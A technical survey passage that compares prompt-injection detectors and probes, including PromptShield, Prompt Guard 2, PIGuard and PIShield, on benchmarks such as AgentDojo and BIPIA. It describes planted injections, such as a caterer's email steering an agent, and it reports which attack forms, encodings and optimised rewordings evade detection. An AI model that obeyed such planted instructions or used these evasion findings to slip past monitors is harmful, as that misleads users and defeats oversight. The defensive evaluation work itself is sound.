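Shire and Kim directly tested whether this kind of remedy also works on texts that people wrote for other purposes. Their DeBERTa classifier had an F1 score (a combination of precision and TPR, with a maximum of 1) of 0.988 on the usual kind of test, and it flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts. They then gave it 1,472 harmless texts about security, system prompts and similar subjects. Of these, 872 came from public collections of chatbot requests and conversations, and the other 600 were written for the researchers' project to resemble attacks.

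The classifier flagged 31.4% of the texts from public collections and 48.1% of the specially written ones. After retraining with 419 hard negatives, it flagged 0.1% of the specially written texts but still flagged 31.0% of the public ones. Varying the number of hard negatives between 100 and 419 made no clear difference to the rate on the public texts. The classifier seems to have learned what the researchers' hard negatives look like, which does little to help people with real questions about system prompts. Shire and Kim did not try hard negatives drawn from the public collections, which might work better.

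Their results also show that changing the threshold does not easily fix the problem. In one of the five trained versions, nearly a third of all 1,472 texts scored above 0.9. Even at the most favourable threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the classifiers flagged 22.6% of the texts from public collections on average.

The shortcut is easier to see in a simpler model. Shire and Kim trained a linear classifier that gives each word or pair of words a fixed weight and adds up the weights of those in the text, adjusted for how often they occur. "Tool" had a weight of 5.9, "disregard" 5.2 and "system" 5.1. As a result, a request for help in writing a system prompt that resists attacks scored 0.85. No one can read DeBERTa's weights this way, so it remains a guess that the larger model relies on similar cues, though its errors fit that explanation. Larger models also don't always do better on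 such texts. Akinrele and Gowda found that a simple word-based classifier stayed competitive with encoders on their own set of hard negatives.

Shire and Kim chose the public texts for their subject matter, so the texts are not a sample of normal traffic. The classifier would rarely flag a caterer's price list, but an assistant for programmers or security staff routinely handles language like that in the public texts. The format also matters. When the researchers wrapped harmless security-related texts in JSON, a structured format that many tools use for their output, the classifier flagged about 72% of them.

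### Who gives the instruction, and where

Some of these false alarms are also less clear-cut than they appear. The FPR was 59% for texts from the public collections that told the model to take on a role, imagine a situation or run something, compared with 25% for the rest. Such a request is harmless when the user types it, but in the caterer's email it would be an instruction in a data position, and a detector might be right to flag it. A classifier that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish the two situations.

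Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, gives the classifier more context but designs the dataset so that location alone isn't enough to identify malicious instructions. Most of the 5,441 prompts consist of a task followed by a document in quotation marks. An added instruction appears either inside the document or after it, and both positions include harmless and malicious instructions. Inside a document, the harmless ones address a human reader, for example by asking someone to correct a due date, while the malicious ones address the model. The harmless instructions also use verbs such as "ignore" and "override". A rule based only on position classifies 54.4% of these prompts correctly, little better than chance.

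A DeBERTa classifier trained on this data detected all 323 test attacks of the two types that come with a document. Both types were in its training data. It flagged none of the 20 hard negatives in the test. It was less accurate at distinguishing instructions for people from instructions for machines, and flagged 21.5% of the documents that contained a harmless instruction for a person.

It also failed on kinds of attack missing from its training. When Akhi drew training and test prompts at random from the same pool, the classifier was right every time. When the test contained three attack types it had never seen, accuracy fell to 75.5%. It caught only 18% of attacks that disguised their text with an encoding. Adding just 24 examples of disguised and divided attacks raised accuracy on the relevant test from 66.7% to 96.5%, but the classifier learned a new shortcut from them. Of 50 harmless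 texts in encodings it hadn't seen before, it accepted 92% before the examples were added and 9% afterward.

The same thing had happened with PIGuard's attacks in unusual formats. Whatever developers add to one class of the training data, they apparently have to add to the other, or the classifier will use the difference to tell the classes apart. This dataset's careful balance did not help much with injections written by people. The classifier caught 22% of 60 such injections from a public collection.

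### Recent systems with few false alarms

A rule-based detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) flagged 3 of the 339 texts in NotInject. Adding a component that matches loosely similar words raised the number to 13. One reason was that a request for the instructions to a chemistry demonstration resembled an attempt to extract a model's own instructions.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaDA-Guard is less prone than other guard models to flag harmless requests that contain unsafe-looking cues. This 8-billion-parameter model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of a text twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe, and chooses the assumption that makes the words more likely. The design may well reduce the model's reliance on shortcuts, since it has to account for every word. However, Lek and colleagues trained it to recognise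 harmful requests and responses, so a low rate of false alarms is no evidence that it catches injections. The caterer's sentence about putting the firm at the top of the list is not harmful in that sense, so there is no obvious reason for a content-safety model to flag it.

### PromptShield and the first 1% of false alarms

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) based the design of PromptShield on how many false alarms would be acceptable. They consider a company that hosts a language model and screens every request to it. Many requests come from people chatting with the model, who have little reason to inject instructions into their own conversations. Nearly any alarm in these chats would be false, and since real injections are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones.

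Jacob and colleagues therefore included harmless chats and harmless application requests in the training data. An application request joins the developer's instructions to some outside text, and all the attacks are in requests of this kind. A detector trained on them receives the developer's instructions along with the outside text, rather than an isolated passage. About half of the 20,000 training texts contain attacks. For the test, they used different source datasets and different phrases to introduce the injected instructions, so that a detector could not succeed by remembering phrases.

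| Detector | Parameters | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield (FLAN-T5-base) | 223 million | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 184 million | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PIGuard, as InjecGuard | 184 million | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 279 million | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
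| ProtectAI v2 | 184 million | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% |

The DeBERTa version of PromptShield caught twice as many attacks as PIGuard at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, although both use the same encoder. This suggests that the training data made a large difference. Some of the gap may exist because PromptShield had trained on requests in the test's format and on some of the same standard attack patterns. Model size also helped, but not consistently. FLAN-T5-base beat a version more than three times its size at 1% FPR, as well as a Llama model with a billion parameters.

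The 8-billion-parameter version's TPR at 1% FPR rose from 62.0% with 1,000 training examples to 94.8% with 20,000. Including chats in the training data reduced false alarms on chats, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 70.9% to 53.7% when the threshold was set for an FPR of 0.05% on application requests.

Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the test data and acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. This could matter at very low false positive rates. The test has about 24,000 texts, including attacks, so a rate of 0.05% corresponds to at most a dozen false alarms, and a few unusual texts could move the threshold considerably.

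### Prompt Guard 2's narrower definition

Meta took a different approach after its first detector, Prompt Guard 1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Prompt Guard 1 as a small encoder with separate labels for jailbreaks and for injections in third-party text. Meta reported a true positive rate of 71% at a false positive rate of 1% on its own injection test. On PromptShield's test, the true positive rate was 12.8%.

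Meta dropped the injection label in the successor, Prompt Guard 2, which it released in April 2025 along with the agent-security system described in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). According to the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the aim of detecting anything that might cause a model to follow an unintended instruction had proved "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would work or do harm.

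Meta also changed the loss. In addition to cross-entropy, training penalises harmless texts that have a large negative energy. In the research that inspired this method, the energy of a text is

*E* = −ln(exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁)).

The question about the warning had logits of 0.4 and 2.4, which give an energy of −2.5. Adding 5 to both logits would lower the energy to −7.5 but leave the score at 0.88, because the score depends only on the difference between them. Cross-entropy would not change either. A strongly negative energy tends to mean that a text resembles the model's training data, and the penalty discourages the model from fitting its harmless training texts too closely. Meta says the new loss ensures that texts similar to known attacks get the highest scores even when the surrounding material is unfamiliar.

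On a private test of jailbreaks, TPR at 1% FPR rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 97.5% for Prompt Guard 2. AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, so anyone looking at it alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement. A smaller version with 22 million parameters caught 88.7% in about a fifth of the time. Meta also ran the detectors in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks. When each detector was allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks and ProtectAI's detector prevented 22.2%.

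The narrow definition seems to reduce false alarms. Shire and Kim found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2% of their security-related texts from public collections, about a third of the rate for their own classifier. But Prompt Guard 2 caught only 36.9% of the attacks in their main test. Many of those attacks use role-play or a false context instead of an open command to disregard instructions, so some of the misses may not be errors under Meta's definition.

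*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary prompts, then tested them on instructions planted in emails and tables. Some of these instructions only changed the model's output, for instance by having it answer in another language, and all three detectors tended to miss these harmlessly worded injections. Across all the attack sets, the injections each detector missed had an average score of 0.01 or less, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

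Another experiment by Biswas indicated that the detectors respond more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction in a document. The method may exaggerate the number of misses, because Biswas put each injection at the end of its document and cut the input off after 512 tokens, which removed the injection from any longer document. Scoring every 512-token window would avoid that problem, but it would not help with the caterer's request. The request is polite, mentions nothing dangerous and doesn't ask the assistant to disregard anything, so a benign label would be correct under Prompt Guard 2's own definition.

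## Fifteen detectors tested on the outputs of agents' tools

A team choosing a detector to protect an agent usually has only published scores to go on. In 2025, Mozilla.ai published a comparison of detectors, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* PIGuard caught 96% of the injections in emails and 94% of those in tables, both from the benchmark BIPIA, and the post called it a strong guardrail against indirect prompt injection. But all the harmless texts were chatbot prompts from a different dataset, so a detector that flagged anything resembling an email or a table would also have scored well. PIGuard's reported precision also implies that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

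In October 2026, Liu (not the Liu who helped develop PIGuard) tested whether such scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. The study covers fifteen detectors that anyone can download, from widely used older classifiers to models released in 2026 for use with agents. It excludes commercial services and two open detectors that flagged every harmless software README they received.

Two LLM judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, served as a comparison. Each judge received the user's request and one tool output, then answered yes or no to whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

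### Replaying the correct tool calls

Most of the test outputs came from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 70 tools and 97 user tasks. The tools are ordinary programs that read or change stored data, so the same calls always return the same results. Each task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it. Testers can insert attacks into placeholder fields in the data, such as the body of an email. The benchmark had 629 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal at its release, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) now counts over 900.

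Liu first ran the listed calls with no attack in the data and no language model choosing the tools, which produced 339 harmless outputs. Liu then put an attack into every placeholder, ran the same calls again and counted an output as injected if it differed from its clean version. In the party organiser's case, a calendar lookup would return the same text both times and count as harmless, while a mailbox search would return the caterer's planted sentence only the second time. A language model could have chosen different tools on the second run, leaving some outputs with no clean version to compare.

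Searching each output for the attack text had failed. AgentDojo returns its data in YAML, a plain-text format that breaks long passages across lines, so the search missed every copy of one multi-line attack and labeled those outputs harmless. Any detector that flagged these outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

The second agent benchmark Liu used was *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It includes JSON databases and a list of correct actions for each task. Replaying 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. The benchmark contains no attacks, so Liu added some to the product names in the shop's catalogue, which a seller would write on a real marketplace.

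The added attacks came from a third benchmark, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction for the agent to book an appointment. Thirty of the instructions are meant to cause direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, and 32 are meant to steal data. Liu planted all 62 and obtained 584 injected outputs.

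Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) introduce BIPIA in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. They plant an instruction at the beginning, middle or end of a document, then ask a model to answer a question about the document or summarise it. The benchmark involves no agent. They split their 250 attack instructions into training and test halves. Liu used BIPIA's emails, tables and code samples, with 1,200 harmless texts and 2,435 that contained attacks from the test half.

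### False alarms on ordinary tool outputs

The detectors flagged from 0% to over 90% of harmless tool outputs, depending on the detector. The table gives results for nine of the fifteen detectors at the default threshold of 0.5. Ordinary text means passages from READMEs, business emails and educational web pages.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | τ-bench outputs flagged |
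|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

A detector that rarely flagged ordinary text could still flag many tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but two thirds of the τ-bench outputs. These outputs are mostly records, lists and short confirmations, which look unlike the text in a collection of chatbot prompts.

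The rankings from the two agent benchmarks agreed much better with each other. Liu compared them using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. For false alarms, the correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67, so they put roughly five pairs in six in the same order. Different people built the two benchmarks, with different tools and formats, so a detector that often flags one agent's harmless tool outputs will probably do the same with another's.

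### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

In Liu's count, a single false alarm is enough to block a task. If a detector flags a share *f* of harmless outputs and the flags are independent, the chance that a task with *n* outputs is blocked is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

AgentDojo's 339 outputs come from 97 tasks, so *n* averages about 3.5. For ProtectAI v2, *f* is 0.301. The chance that all of an average task's outputs pass is 0.699 to the power of 3.5, or about 0.29, so the formula predicts that about 71% of tasks are blocked. The observed figure was 69.1%.

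| Detector | Outputs flagged (of 339) | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 102 | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 100 | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 108 | 74% | 53.6% |
| Sheltron | 36 | 32% | 28.9% |

PIGuard flagged 100 outputs and blocked 58 tasks, while ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 and blocked 67, because PIGuard's flags more often fell in the same task. Prompt Guard 1 flagged the most outputs of the four detectors but blocked only 52 tasks. Liu doesn't investigate why some detectors' flags are more concentrated. One plausible reason is that an agent often calls the same tool several times in a task, so a detector that reacts to one tool's format will flag several outputs in that task and none in others.

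Unequal task lengths also make the prediction too high. Suppose half of the tasks had one output and the other half had six. The average would still be 3.5, but with *f* at 0.3 the detector would block 30% of the short tasks and 88% of the long ones, or 59% overall instead of 71%. Unequal lengths can't explain the difference between PIGuard and ProtectAI v2, since both screened the same tasks.

By the same formula, a detector would need an FPR of about 0.3% to block no more than 1% of tasks with 3.5 outputs. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true FPR of nearly 0.9% could have done the same by chance, and it would block about 3% of tasks. The share may be higher for a real agent, which often takes wrong turns and makes more calls than the correct list contains.

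Debenedetti and colleagues had already tried ProtectAI's detector in 2024 in a working agent, which they stopped whenever the detector flagged an output. Attack success fell to 8%, but under attack the agent completed only 21% of the users' tasks, compared with 50% without the detector. Some of the apparent protection probably came from false alarms, since a stopped agent can't carry out an attack. Some tasks were also lost because the detector correctly stopped the agent.

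### Rankings that change with the benchmark

The next table shows the share of injections that each detector caught when Liu set its threshold for a 1% FPR on the same benchmark.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
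| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between those two benchmarks was 0.01, so a detector's rank on BIPIA was no help in predicting its rank on AgentDojo. The correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.28, and Prismor and Sheltron nearly swapped ranks. That correlation was not statistically significant, but a moderate correlation can easily miss significance with only fifteen detectors, so rankings on the two agent benchmarks may still be related. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender did well on both.

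PIGuard's result on AgentDojo depends heavily on the threshold. At the default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the injections and flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Its AUROC was 0.83, but some harmless outputs scored higher than nearly all the injections.

The 1% threshold depends on very few outputs. Liu's main AgentDojo test has 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs. Liu ran the tasks with three attack wordings, so the harmless set apparently contains only 195 different outputs, each included three times. Two false alarms among those 195 would exceed 1%. Resampling the data gave PIGuard a 95% interval of 0% to 4.4%, so its poor result is fairly reliable. The Llama judge's interval ran from 26.6% to 75.2% because a few harmless outputs had high scores.

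The test is also lenient because its harmless examples exclude the clean versions of the other 144 outputs, which contain placeholders. Liu's figures imply that PIGuard flagged about 61 of those clean versions, or 42%, at the default threshold. A deployed detector would have to let such outputs through too, so the threshold for a 1% FPR might be even higher. Liu also set every threshold on the test data and used only fixed attacks. An attacker who adapted to a detector would lower these detection rates further.

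In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a similar problem with probes he trained himself on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Probes are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when he left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

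Many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a detector can give the right answer just by recognising the dataset. In a separate test, a classifier identified which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including rebalancing the data and removing the features that identify a dataset, and none closed the gap.

### The training data behind the scores

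To explain the changes in rank, Liu searched the published training data of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs for text from the benchmarks. The other detectors' developers have not released enough data for the same search. The search compared the opening characters of each attack and each document, ignoring spacing and capitalization. It would miss paraphrases, so the true overlap could be larger.

PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. They included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 6 of its 50 code attacks, but none from the test half. Training on one half and testing on the other is ordinary practice in machine learning, and using only test-half attacks lowered PIGuard's detection rate only slightly, from 97.9% to 95.1%. But the two halves have the same authors and their attacks are planted in the same kinds of documents, so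 a high score on the test half is weak evidence of how well PIGuard detects attacks in tool outputs.

PIGuard's training data also contained some of BIPIA's harmless documents, including 31% of the emails and 22% of the code samples, but only 0.3% of the tables. Most of the harmless documents in the test are tables, so the repeated ones make up roughly 5% of the harmless documents and can't account for much of the score.

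Liu could also test whether training on an attack's wording helps a detector catch it. PIGuard had trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts in which the attack followed a general request. When the instructions appeared in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. The comparison is rough, because the nine may happen to be easier to detect. Still, if PIGuard had simply memorised attacks, it would probably have caught clearly more of the familiar ones.

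The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. It scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu searched the five relevant datasets and found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. If so, attacks inside tool responses would be useful training material even if their wording differs from that of the attacks the detector later encounters.

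The evidence suggests this explanation, but two audited detectors are too few to confirm it. Horizon-Labs, with 308 million parameters, is also larger than PIGuard and accepts inputs four times as long. Liu truncated longer outputs at PIGuard's limit of 512 tokens, which may have removed some injections, although PIGuard's 73.1% at the default threshold suggests that most remained.

Prompt Guard 2 also did well on both agent benchmarks, although its documentation mentions no training on agents' data. Its narrow definition of an attack may be the reason. Meta trained it to find open commands addressed to the model, and most of AgentDojo's attacks take that form, while BIPIA's are often plain requests. The wording of an attack may therefore matter as much as the form of the surrounding text. Wolf Defender's results are harder to interpret because its training data is private and its developers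 had evaluated it on attacks taken from AgentDojo.

### Attacks that nearly every detector missed

All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA covers more goals. Yi and colleagues divide its text attacks into three kinds. Task-irrelevant attacks ask for an unrelated job, task-relevant attacks garble the answer to the user's question, and targeted attacks pursue an aim such as advertising or fraud. Its code attacks either spy on the user's computer or damage it.

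A task-irrelevant attack might ask for unrelated research or a sentiment analysis, so its wording doesn't sound dangerous. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 93% of these attacks, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

The detectors had different weaknesses on the remaining attacks. Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant attacks and 88% of targeted ones, but only 16% of the code attacks that damage a computer. The Qwen judge caught 61% of those code attacks and 69% of the spying ones, but just 1% of task-relevant attacks. The caterer's sentence would probably count as targeted, since that group includes marketing, so Sheltron might catch it.

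The judge may have failed because Liu's prompt asked about unrequested actions or tasks, and an instruction to write the answer backwards is arguably neither. Liu tried only one prompt, and judges can be very sensitive to wording. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of a judge prompt, and the share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. A broader prompt might therefore catch the attacks that Liu's judge missed only by flagging most harmless emails too.

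Giving a small classifier the user's request didn't help. Liu put the request in the segment of Sheltron's input meant for trusted text. AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and the false alarm rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so the model may never have been trained on such inputs.

### Removing the markup

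Some false alarms come from formatting. Many of the READMEs that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links, and contained no instructions. When Liu stripped the markup, the share of READMEs flagged fell from 24.6% to 5.6% for PIGuard and from 9.8% to 4.2% for ProtectAI v2.

The same approach worked on tool outputs. YAML puts a key such as "sender" or "subject" before each value. Removing the keys reduced the share of harmless outputs that PIGuard flagged in the main AgentDojo test from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of injections it caught barely changed, from 73.1% to 74.3%. A developer could make this change without retraining the detector.

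At a threshold strict enough for a 1% false positive rate, though, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the injections, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Most of the harmless outputs now scored below 0.5, but a few still scored as high as the attacks.

Labeling the source of the text can have an even larger effect. Sheltron accepts such a label, and when Liu labeled the text a tool result instead of "other", false alarms on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. On AgentDojo they fell from 28.6% to 10.6%, but the share of injections caught at a 1% false positive rate also fell, from 30.3% to 20.1%.

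Since format alone can change the FPR this much, the exact rates from AgentDojo and τ-bench probably won't carry over to a working agent. The tools in both benchmarks return short, tidy records from invented databases, while real tools return long documents, web pages and error messages. Liu advises developers to measure false alarms on the outputs of their own agent's tools. They can do this without any attacks by recording ordinary tasks with trusted data.

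## TaskTracker and later detectors that read the model's hidden states

Unlike the detectors in Liu's comparison, some detectors read the internal state of the model they protect. Like PIGuard's encoder, a language model represents each token as a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector, partly through attention, which draws in information from earlier tokens. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in several of the tests below, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

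A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole input. The model also uses that state to predict the first word of its answer. If the model has registered the caterer's request as something to do, that state may contain a trace of it before the model writes anything. The model computes the state anyway, so a probe that reads it adds little computation.

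### Comparing the model before and after it reads a text

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, which reads the last token's hidden state twice. The first reading comes when the model has only the user's request, and the second when it has also read the external text. At a given layer, the detector computes

Δ = *h*(request + text) − *h*(request).

A linear probe then converts this difference into a score between 0 and 1, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·Δ + *b*))). It learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labeled examples.

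Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. After the party organiser's question it is (2, 1). A harmless email moves it to (2.5, 1.2), and the caterer's email moves it to (2.7, 3.1), so the differences are (0.5, 0.2) and (0.7, 2.1). With weights of (0.5, 2) and a constant of −2, the harmless email scores 0.21 and the caterer's scores 0.93. Now suppose another user's question puts the model at (1, 4), and a harmless text moves it to (1.4, 4.3). A rule that flagged any state whose second number was above 3 would flag this text. TaskTracker scores only the difference, (0.4, 0.3), and the result is 0.23. Subtraction removes much of what the user's request contributes to the hidden state, which matters because users can ask for anything.

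Abdelnabi and colleagues built their training examples from Wikipedia paragraphs and questions about them. To make the injected versions, they inserted another task, such as a trivia question, at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. They used malicious instructions and jailbreaks only in the tests. They also wrapped every input in a template that asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, and read the model's hidden state before it could answer. The template was unnecessary on the one model they tried without it.

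On six models of the time, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3, the best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99. The layer made a large difference; on Mistral 7B, AUROC was 0.70 at the lowest layer and 0.999 at layer 23. In one of the harder tests, the harmless texts contained the same questions as the texts with injections, but phrased as part of the prose. On this test, probes on a small model, Phi-3, had an AUROC of 0.58 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23, so probes on deeper layers could distinguish a question put to the model from one that is part of a text.

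These were strong results for 2024, but the models only answered questions about documents and did not use tools. On a private Microsoft collection with longer documents, code and synthetic emails, TaskTracker's AUROC fell to 0.934, below the 0.959 of Microsoft's commercial classifier. Retraining TaskTracker on similar data raised its AUROC to 0.989. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what the differences captured. They tried two simple evasions, and both failed. They later entered TaskTracker as a defence in LLMail-Inject, a public contest.

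### PIShield and a probe for agents

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the comparison with the user's request and gives the model only the external text. It reads the hidden state of the last token at a single layer, chosen by training a logistic regression classifier on each layer and keeping the layer whose classifier is most accurate on validation data. The training set has 10,000 clean texts of up to 10,000 words and 10,000 with an inserted instruction. The final layer was not the best, perhaps because it is specialised for predicting the next word.

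With Llama-3.1-8B, PIShield flagged an average of 0.5% of harmless texts across six datasets and missed an average of 1.4% of injections across eight. It took 33 milliseconds per text, compared with 519 for TaskTracker. In the same tests, TaskTracker flagged 86% and 71% of the harmless texts in two datasets of long documents, possibly because a long document moves the hidden state a long way whether or not it contains an instruction.

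PIShield's false positive rate was measured mostly on passages from question-answering tests, which seldom contain instructions. Zou and colleagues designed the probe to find instructions of any kind, and they warn that it may flag texts that legitimately contain them, which would include much ordinary email.

Zou and colleagues also tested PIShield against an attacker with full access to the guarded model, the detection model and the probe. The attacker revised each injection over 100 rounds to lower the probe's score while still steering the model toward the desired answer. PIShield missed 2% of these injections on one dataset and none on three others. They suggest this is because wording that makes the model obey an injection also makes the injection easier to detect. This is plausible, but they tried only one optimisation method with a small budget, on 100 texts per dataset.

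Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, extended probes to agents. They recorded eight models working through AgentDojo's tasks, the largest being Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. They labeled each point where the agent was about to act as "exposed" if the latest tool output contained an injection. On tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer that did best on the test itself.

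### Five signals and two outcomes

The label "exposed" applies whether or not the agent obeyed, as does the label "injected" in PIShield's training data. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) asked whether such detectors do equally well on the attacks that work. They tested two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, with 2,000 attacks each and the same 1,000 harmless texts. Every input placed the user's task above the external content.

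The researchers recorded how each model responded, and a language model judged every response twice, with a further review of doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response visibly did what the attacker wanted, not if it merely quoted or discussed the injection. To get more successes, the researchers replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with strengthened versions that worked. In the final sets, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma. Because of this selection, these numbers are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in practice.

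Gupta and Tembey compared five signals, including PIShield and the exposure probe from Dong and colleagues. They adapted a third, the role probe, from Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion. It measures how closely the hidden states of the external text resemble those of a system message. Another signal uses J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates hidden states into words the model may be about to use. A classifier then looks for concepts such as "injection" or "fraud". This signal also uses the first 20 tokens of the response, so it can't always raise an alarm before the model starts writing.

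Attention Tracker reads attention weights instead of hidden states. An attention head is a component of a layer that distributes its attention over the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. For each of a few selected heads, the detector adds up the last token's attention to the user's task, *A*(task), and to the external text, *A*(text). Its score is

1 − average of *A*(task) / (*A*(task) + *A*(text)).

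A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the task and 0.1 to the text contributes a score of 0.25, which rises to 0.75 if an injection reverses these shares. AlignSentinel, another detector, uses attention to compare an instruction with the user's task.

The table shows how well each signal separated successful and failed attacks from the harmless texts, as AUROC.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
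|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones, while the other three signals were better at detecting successful attacks. On Gemma, J-lens was barely better than chance at detecting successful attacks.

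A single overall score hides this. On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker had overall AUROCs of 0.793 and 0.794, so they looked interchangeable. The overall figure is an average of the two outcomes, weighted by how many attacks had each:

overall AUROC = *s* × AUROC(successful) + (1 − *s*) × AUROC(failed),

where *s* is the share of attacks that succeed. Here *s* was 0.4. If Qwen had resisted 95% of the attacks and the separate AUROCs had stayed the same, PIShield would have scored 0.88 and Attention Tracker 0.70. A developer would then choose PIShield, although it is much worse on the few attacks that get through. The more robust the guarded model is, the more misleading the overall score can be.

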